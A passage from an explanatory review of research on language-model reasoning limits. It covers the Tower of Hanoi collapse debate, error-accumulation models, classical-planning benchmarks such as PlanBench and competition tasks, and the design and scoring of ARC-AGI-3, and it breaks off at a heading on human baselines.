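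In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap places along a row with one empty cell, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The fourth puzzle, Blocks World, is an old planning test in which the solver restacks blocks.

A simulator replayed each answer. It accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even one longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each had up to 64,000 tokens per answer and 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Some of the tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini.

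On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model scored zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

Two further results made the paper famous. Reasoning models wrote more reasoning as puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were far below the token limit. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size.

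"The Illusion of Thinking" also gave models pseudocode for Checker Jumping, and their accuracy still collapsed, as it had on Tower of Hanoi. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because its pseudocode is a backtracking search, which tries moves and undoes the ones that lead nowhere. Following it step by step could take far more work than writing out the solution, whereas the Hanoi pseudocode leads straight to the answer.

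### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying it was "obvious satire", but adds that it identified real problems. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an error-ridden joke. Its origin doesn't settle whether its arguments are right. Lawsen corrected some of the mistakes in a second version.

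One argument is that the solutions to the larger puzzles are too long to write out within the 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000. This is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles above 12 disks from their revised paper. But 8 disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes in a second version that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing a transcript in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long".

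The models may have stopped early in some answers, but that cannot explain most of the failures, because the mistakes came too soon. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks, around move 100 of 1,023.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answer explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials per size, it still failed consistently from about 8 disks. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the puzzle's structure causes the failures, because splitting the answer leaves just as many moves to get right, and occasional errors would still ruin the solution.

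The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. This did worse, with trouble starting at four disks, and in most trials the pair cycled through legal moves without solving the puzzle. The copies kept writing at length even on puzzles they never solved, so models don't always reduce their effort when a puzzle is too hard for them.

Lawsen's strongest point is about River Crossing. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study marked models as failing those cases. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases. They argue that their main finding still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. This is correct for the models they tested.

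It does not extend to all reasoning models, however. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with two-person boats, or with four-person boats and up to 100 pairs. It struggled most with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences work. The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the 197 crossings need no search. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, with every actor staying beside their own agent. Because the replication used a different model, it cannot establish that impossible puzzles caused the earlier failures, although its abstract implies that they did.

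### Writing out moves and writing a program

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy reliably.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, reproduced some of the Apple results before writing *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model on its own when ordinary chatbots can run code. On this view, it is sensible for a model to write less when faced with thousands of tedious moves. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare their test to an exam that makes students integrate by hand, although software could do it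 instantly.

The two sides are discussing different abilities. A correct program is evidence that a model knows a method, while a correct list of 1,023 moves is evidence that it can carry out the method without error. Neither is strong evidence about planning, because the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi leaves no choices to make. A model that fails when given the algorithm has a problem with execution, which is a real weakness but a narrower one than an inability to reason.

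### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the earlier formula for accumulated errors puts its success rate on $n$ disks at

$$P_n = (1-e)^{2^n-1}$$

With one error per thousand moves, the formula gives a success rate of 77% for 8 disks, 36% for 10 and 2% for 12. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. A low, steady error rate per move therefore looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks. The formula also explains why supplying the algorithm made no difference, if the models already knew it and made their errors in carrying it out.

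Shojaee and colleagues tested a related idea, that unlucky random choices cause the collapse. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them more chances of an unlucky choice. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 8 disks when the randomness was switched off, but with it on, the model solved 18.2% of attempts at 8 disks and collapsed at 9. Unlucky choices are therefore not the main cause. But a model can make mistakes even when nothing is random, so this experiment doesn't rule out accumulating errors.

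Assuming a constant error rate per move is still too simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error on the 10-disk puzzle around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would solve the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 73% of the time, but its actual score was nearly perfect, so its error rate per move must be lower in short answers than in long ones.

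Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. At each step of a repetitive task, a model needs to attend to only a few earlier tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting errors are related to one another and build up as the task gets longer. The output stays correct until the total error crosses a threshold. For a task of length $c$, they derive the accuracy

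$$a(c) = \frac{\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)} = \Pr\left[\chi^2_q < \frac{q}{rc^2}\right]$$

$r$ reflects the noise per token, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The first expression uses the gamma function and its incomplete version. The second expresses the same quantity as a probability, where $\chi^2_q$ is the sum of $q$ squared random errors, each drawn from a standard bell curve. Accuracy stays near 100% at first and falls quickly once $c$ approaches $1/\sqrt{r}$.

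To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli asked for the first $c$ moves of the 10-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave an exact rule for every move. When the move number is written in binary, the position of its last 1, counted from the right, determines which disk moves. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves.

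The curve fitted all three models, with $q$ close to 3. The formula gives an accuracy of about 60% at a length of $1/\sqrt{r}$, which is 115 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 for DeepSeek-R1. The table compares the fitted curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a constant error rate chosen to agree with it at 100 moves.

| Moves requested | Threshold formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
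| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |
| 400 | 3% | 30% |

Raju and Netrapalli ran about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, and the formula described nearly all of them well. It failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition. They suspected that the model was switching methods as the numbers got longer, and when they made it follow one method, the formula worked again. Based on their theory, they also gave each digit a label so that the model could find it more easily. With these labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on multiplication than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

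The evidence supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the mechanism behind it. The formula assumes that errors reinforce one another, but a version in which errors are unrelated fits about as well. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the version with reinforcing errors mainly because its values of $q$ are easier to interpret.

Accuracy falls even more abruptly on some other tasks. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests whether models can count a row of repeated items. One leading model was almost always exactly right up to 317 items and then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Across 294 sets of measurements, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the model's limit. If the error rate were constant, the row would have to grow to about seven times its length for accuracy to fall that far. Under the threshold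 formula with $q = 3$, it would have to grow to about twice its length. Counting is a different task, but these results are another reason not to treat the steps of a long answer as independent risks of error.

### Ten disks and twelve

Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got more than 100 moves right with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. This is hard to explain by the number of moves alone. Shojaee and colleagues saw it as a sign that the model applies its method inconsistently.

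A difference in how many moves a model makes before its first mistake could be chance if it comes from single attempts. At a constant error rate of 1% per move, about 40% of attempts contain a mistake within 50 moves, and about 37% get through 100 moves without one. A difference between averages over 25 attempts would be harder to dismiss, because those averages would normally stay within about 20% of the true figure.

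The shortest solution to the 12-disk puzzle begins by moving the top ten disks to the third peg, which takes the same 1,023 moves as solving the 10-disk puzzle. If Claude does go wrong sooner with 12 disks, the size of the whole task must be affecting how it handles these opening moves. It might reason less carefully when the answer would be very long, or try to abbreviate it, and either would fit the drop in reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues recorded. Raju and Netrapalli, who kept to 10 disks throughout, let $r$ and $q$ vary with the prompt, so their formula could accommodate the difference but would not have predicted it.

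Accumulating errors therefore explain most of the collapse, but perhaps not all of it.

### One move per call

If long answers go wrong because errors build up, a harness that gives the model one move at a time and checks each one should help. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the best strategy in the prompt and no other tools. In their simplest version, each call to the model contains only the current position and asks for the next move and the resulting position. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once, and it tended to beat a method that let the model make as many moves as it could before restarting.

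On Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini got any given step wrong at most 8% of the time. That error rate is far too high to complete the 4,095 moves of the 12-disk puzzle reliably, but taking a majority vote at each step can fix this. If every step had an 8% error rate and the errors were independent, a majority of 15 votes would be wrong about six times in a million, and the model would solve the 12-disk puzzle about 97% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé credit the breakthrough to Meyerson and colleagues, who in 2025 used single steps and voting to complete a million-step task, the length of a 20-disk puzzle, without an error.

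Voting did not fix the errors in Checker Jumping, which cluster on a few hard steps. On some of these steps, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually because it left one red checker out of a long row of identical ones. When most votes share the same mistake, adding more makes that mistake more likely to win. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number.

LEAD, the method that gives the paper its name, overcomes many of the hard steps by looking ahead. When votes disagree, the model writes out the next eight steps from both the current position and the one before it, and the harness compares what these attempts imply for the disputed move. The model often gets a hard step right as part of a longer run when it struggles with that step alone. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero with voting to 76% with LEAD. GPT-5.2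 reached 80% with 17 of each colour.

A 13-checker puzzle takes only 195 moves, but o4-mini used about 7 million tokens on each solution. Still, the results show that the point of collapse can shift substantially without any change to the model.

### Newer models with and without code

More recent models still struggle with long calculations when they have to do them in text. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a puzzle about hidden rules. Each rule turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1 by adding up many small terms and checking whether the total is odd or even. The model is given some of the terms and 32 worked examples, and has to find the next term. It must calculate what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel that out, which takes roughly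 4,000 small calculations when there are 255 known terms.

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the bottom row were server errors. The known terms are always correct, so a mistake in one term cannot affect the next, and the scores fall because the calculation within a single step grows. The rules are also random, so it is very unlikely that the models had seen them before. At least for this puzzle, this weakens the objection that a model is only recalling a working program when it writes one.

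Koplow and colleagues then tested whether writing the program was enough without running it. Two smaller Qwen3 models solved one step with code, then had to solve the next without running any code, with the successful program still in view. Both scored below 1%, even with three chances to revise their answers.

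## Classical planning in PlanBench and the planning competition

A solver that knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi has nothing left to decide. In classical planning, a branch of AI research that goes back to the early 1970s, the solver has to choose its actions but knows all the rules in advance, unlike the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game. Language models face strong competition on these tasks from planners, which are programs that search for solutions and that researchers have spent decades developing.

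### States, actions and goals

A planning task consists of a set of facts $F$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state $s_0$ and a goal $s_\star$. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, give the standard definition. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action $a$ has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. Taking the action in state $s$ produces the state

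$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

A plan is a sequence of actions in which every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal.

Blocksworld, the most popular test, has a hand that moves one block at a time. In an example from Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, block A sits on B, B sits on C, and D stands alone on the table. (The letters replace the original block names.) The goal is to have C on A and B on D. A validator replays a proposed plan and checks each step against the current state:

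| Action | Preconditions | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lift A off B | A is on B with nothing on top, and the hand is empty | The hand holds A, and B is clear |
| Put A on the table | The hand holds A | A is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Lift B off C | B is on C with nothing on top, and the hand is empty | The hand holds B, and C is clear |
| Put B on D | The hand holds B, and D is clear | B is on D, and the hand is empty |
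| Lift C off the table | C is on the table with nothing on top, and the hand is empty | The hand holds C |
| Put C on A | The hand holds C, and A is clear | C is on A, and the hand is empty |

The validator then confirms that both parts of the goal are true. A plan that began by lifting B would fail at the first step because A is still on top of it. The validator doesn't compare plans with a reference answer, so it also accepts an eight-step plan that puts B on the table and picks it up again before placing it on D.

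Both plans are valid, but only the six-step plan is as short as possible, so a planner that finds a valid plan achieves less than one that finds a shortest plan. Finding a plan in one case also differs from guaranteeing results in every case. A planner with a full guarantee never returns an invalid plan (soundness) and, given enough time and memory, finds a plan whenever one exists (completeness).

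Obfuscation replaces names such as "lift" and "on" with arbitrary ones such as "xqz" throughout a task. The preconditions and effects stay the same, so every plan for the original task has a counterpart of the same length. A classical planner works just as well with the new names because it only checks whether facts match. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about stacking things, and familiar words let it draw on that training. With arbitrary names, it has to work from the stated preconditions and effects alone.

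### PlanBench and the claim that language models cannot plan

A group at Arizona State University introduced PlanBench in 2022 and kept testing new models on one part of it, 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report that the best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. No such model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, a version with obfuscated names. They gave GPT-4 a key for translating the names back, and it still solved only 10%. They took this as evidence that language models produce plans by approximate retrieval, recalling text that resembles the problem, and that this would never be enough for planning in general.

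In September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did much better than earlier models, solving 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the obfuscated ones. When random strings replaced the names, it solved 37.3%, but Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the prompt format, so the names may not account for the whole drop. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger tasks, which had ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. The preview version also seemed to have a cap on its reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

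The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks in every version, in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, taking about 40 seconds per task and costing $42 per 100 tasks. This result showed little more than that a language model could find valid plans for small tasks described in familiar words, which critics who said such models "cannot plan" had doubted.

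### New tasks from the planning competition

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains (sets of rules) from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. The researchers later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, to the study.

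Each model received the task in PDDL, the formal language that planners take as input, along with two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt, no tools and its provider's default output limit. The validator VAL checked the plans. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best planner was Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks and solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA, an older planner that many studies use for comparison. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20.

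| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
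| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains, so it is safer to call Gemini competitive with the best planners than better than them. Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201 without Childsnack, and by 204 to 200 without Spanner. Both domains involve repetitive patterns of action, which suit language models. Picking the best of the study's three planners for each domain in hindsight would solve 253 tasks.

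Small differences between cells also mean little, because each model attempted each task only once. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with meaningless names than with ordinary ones, and it is hard to see why meaningless names would help.

Obfuscation reduced the number of tasks solved by about a quarter for GPT-5 and about 40% for DeepSeek-R1 (from 157 to 93), but by only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini may recognise the domains despite the new names and then use prior knowledge of them. Corrêa and colleagues checked its written reasoning for this and found that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. For example, it inferred that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban.

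Gemini lost seven of 141 tasks in the domains it did not recognise and seven of 104 in the domains it did. If recognition explained the high score, Gemini should have lost many more tasks in the unrecognised domains. Recognition may still have helped with individual tasks, but it cannot explain the total. Gemini used far more reasoning tokens on obfuscated tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536, so a larger allowance might have closed some of the remaining gap.

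The planners run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues say the planners use orders of magnitude less energy and time, so a planner is probably the better choice for anyone who already has a task written in PDDL. Their results are still strong evidence that the best language models find valid plans for many large tasks, including tasks whose names offer no clues to their meaning.

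### Studies that still find failure

Several other studies, two of them from October 2026, reach more pessimistic conclusions. They include the study by Kokel and colleagues, *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026). Their test conditions differ considerably from those in the competition study.

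| Study | Models | Output limit in tokens | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokel and colleagues | 15 models, including o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT OSS 120B | 1,000 (4,000 for GPT OSS) | None |
| Monti and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini, GPT OSS 120B | 32,768 for the GPT models | None, then a planner |
| Debnath and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-72B | 2,048 | None |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each | 4,096 for complete plans | None, then tools for looking and acting |

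SokoBench reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with one player, one box and one goal, so the solution is a single move repeated the right number of times. Accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. The models mostly miscounted, and a small chance of miscounting at each cell adds up, as described for the Tower of Hanoi. In longer corridors they also often repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. In January 2026 Monti and colleagues described the drop in accuracy as a possible "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity", although there is nothing to plan in a corridor. In the abstract of the journal version, they drop that phrase and point to accumulating errors and trouble with counting characters.

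How the task is presented probably matters too. SokoBench draws the corridor as a row of symbols, which the model must count. The competition tasks specify in PDDL which cells are next to each other, so the model doesn't have to count. On those tasks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 10 full Sokoban puzzles with ordinary names but none with obfuscated names. Monti and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schepanowski and Ling on the 8-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles around a small board. In that study, models without tools made illegal moves, went round in circles or gave up early, which are failures of search and can't be explained by counting errors.

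*ACPBench Hard* tests the separate judgements involved in planning rather than whole plans. Its 1,040 questions cover judgements such as which actions are possible now, what an action would change, and which actions can never become possible. o1-preview scored 89% on what an action changes, 44% on listing all the possible actions, and 12% on naming one that can never become possible. Across all models, most of the few correct answers to this last type of question were either "none" or the observation that a block cannot be stacked on itself.

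Some of the low scores reflect the format. The list of possible actions has to be complete and exact, and partial credit would raise o1-preview's score from 44% to 57%. o1-preview scored 26% when asked for the position of the first faulty step in a plan, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one. The limit of 1,000 tokens is also very tight for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 on six of the eight question types, which suggests that it didn't have enough room to reason.

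A newer study gives the weak spots a better foundation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran the same questions on open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and compared statistical models of the results. The one they preferred gives each language model $i$ two abilities, $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$, and each question $j$ two difficulties, $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$. The probability of a correct answer is

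$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1})\,\sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. The first ability covers the immediate consequences of actions, and it improved with model size and with more reasoning. The second covers what can or must eventually happen, and it hardly improved at all.

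Huang and colleagues conclude that a model can use a list of everything reachable but cannot produce one. Their evidence is mixed. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list, its score on facts that can never become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Its score on actions that can never become possible rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%, so something other than the missing list must also make those questions hard. They tested no leading commercial models.

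These results are compatible with the competition results, because a solver can find a plan without answering every question that a planner answers. For example, it may not be able to name a state that no sequence of actions can reach. Poor scores on these questions count against using a model as a component inside a planner, which is the use Kokel and colleagues had in mind.

To isolate the effect of names, Debnath and colleagues replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the predicate and action names in 40 small Blocksworld tasks. The share of tasks solved was 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0%, respectively. Since the tasks were otherwise identical, the drop must come from the names. Its size is uncertain with only 40 tasks, though, and the 95% intervals for the first and last figures overlap slightly.

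Qwen 2.5-72B is also an old model, and it had to fit its reasoning and its plan into 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed much more reasoning when the names were meaningless, so part of Qwen's drop may come from running out of tokens. The experiment shows that names can greatly affect a model's performance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6% loss better indicates their effect on strong models.

The same study tried to predict how hard a task is without solving it. The best predictor was a classical estimate that assumes actions never make any fact false, so a block that is clear stays clear. Its correlation with the length of the shortest plan averaged 0.93 across three domains. A system could use this estimate to send easy tasks to a language model and hard ones to a planner, but the estimate doesn't account for the names used in a task, which affect only the language model.

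### Shortest plans

None of the results so far bear on whether language models find the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro in Blocksworld. In their main tasks, certain target blocks sit in separate towers, and the goal is to stack them on top of one another. The length of the shortest plan is then

$$C = \sum_{b} 2\,d(b) + 2(k-1)$$

where $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$, and $k$ is the number of targets. Each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each target except the lowest takes two to place. With one target under seven blocks and another under three, the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps.

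Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 targets. LAMA had difficulty at about 25, and an optimal planner, which guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the tasks. But Bohnet and colleagues gave that planner only 60 seconds, and the tasks suit a language model unusually well. The towers don't interact, so Gemini can clear them one after another, and its reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens per step of the plan. A short program could do the same without search, but a general planner starts without the information that the task can be split up this way.

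When the researchers put two targets in each tower, so that the order of the moves mattered more, Gemini still found valid plans for about 58% of the tasks, but shortest plans for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Even with separate towers, the paper reports a shortest-plan rate of only 21%, which seems to contradict its statement that Gemini stays strictly on the optimal line whenever it succeeds.

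Gemini can therefore find shortest plans when a task breaks into independent parts, but it does so far less often when the parts interact. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan in their evaluation, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest ones.

### Acting step by step, and tasks with no solution

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested models on the same tasks in two formats. In the first, the model wrote out a complete plan. In the second, it used tools to inspect the situation and take one action at a time, and the attempt ended if an action's preconditions did not hold. The best score fell from 78% in the first format to 40% in the second, even though the second should never be harder, since the model can work out a whole plan before acting and then carry it out. Models using the second format checked the current state before only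 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure.

The study used older models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods it tested were designed for them. Ending the attempt at the first impossible action is also severe, and the researchers acknowledge that simply reporting the error would help the agents. A larger suite, the Agent Planning Benchmark, separates planning failures from execution failures, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that it has no formal model of each task for checking every action.

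Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al. and Valmeekam et al. both included tasks that have no solution. The older models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts. o1-preview recognised it in 27 of 100 Blocksworld tasks and wrote a full but impossible plan in 54. With random names, it also declared 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible. The competition study counts only the plans a model finds, so it does not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would do better.

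A validator supplies part of the missing guarantee, because a system that discards every plan that fails the check never returns a bad one. Valmeekam and colleagues mention an earlier system of this kind, in which a language model kept proposing plans until one passed. It solved 82% of a subset of the PlanBench tasks. But when such a system finds no valid plan, one may still exist.

A language model can also translate the problem into PDDL and leave the planning to a planner, but the planner's guarantee then covers only the translated problem. Monti and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on their corridors, and accuracy improved only modestly. Only 7 of the 320 runs failed on syntax, but in many of the others the planner returned a perfect plan for a corridor that the model had given the wrong length. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness when they had Qwen3.5-27B write programs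 to explore its tasks. The answer was right whenever the program explored the task correctly, but this happened on only 325 of the 1,040 questions.

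## Learning unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

A player of ARC-AGI-3, unlike a classical planner, starts without knowing the goal or what any action does. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few controls, and must experiment to learn how the game works and how to win. When ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In November, a model scored 100%. Part of the rise came from better models, and another part came from a change in what the models could remember between moves.

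The two earlier versions used static puzzles. François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the new benchmark, ARC Prize suspects that developers had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that numbers stand for in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither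 ARC nor the colour code.

### Games without instructions

The foundation's own studio built 135 games for ARC-AGI-3. Each has a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The game waits for the player to act, so quick reflexes don't help. In one game, ls20, the player carries a symbol around a map, changes it along the way and brings it to an object it must match. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains these rules, but players have to work them out for themselves. The original instructions told models only that they were playing a game, that the goal was to win, and how to send a move.

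Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine mechanisms from earlier ones, which makes ARC-AGI-3 partly a test of composition. The games leave out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and rely on basic notions, such as that objects persist and can collide. The designers treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

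ARC-AGI-3 lists four abilities that a player needs. Exploration means gathering information by acting, and modelling means turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out what to aim for. Planning and execution means choosing a route to the goal and correcting it on the way. The score combines all four, so a low score doesn't show which of them failed.

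Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, whose developers must agree not to keep the data. It keeps the last 55 fully private for a competition. The scores below are from the semi-private games unless otherwise noted.

### Scoring by number of actions

ARC Prize scores models by Relative Human Action Efficiency, which compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. If the baseline for level $l$ of a game is $h_l$ actions and the model completes the level in $a_l$, the level score is

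$$S_l = \left[\min\left\{\frac{h_l}{a_l},\ 1.15\right\}\right]^2$$

If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 25, the ratio is 0.8 and the level score is 0.8² = 0.64. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25. One that takes five times as many scores 0.04, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point. As printed, the formula gives a very quick win a score of up to 1.15² ≈ 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.

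Later levels count for more. If the model completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, the score for the game is

$$E = \min\left\{\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right\}$$

with zero for uncompleted levels. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a score of 0.64 on level 4 contributes 0.64 × 4/21, or about 0.12. The first fraction is a ceiling. A model that completes five of the six levels cannot score more than 15/21, or 71%, however fast it plays. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

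A score of 100% therefore requires a model to complete every level of every game. The model can still fall short of the human baseline on some levels, although ARC Prize has described 100% as matching the baseline on every level. For example, a model that earns 1.15 on each of the first five levels can take about 26% more actions than the baseline on the sixth and still get full marks.

### Who set the human baseline

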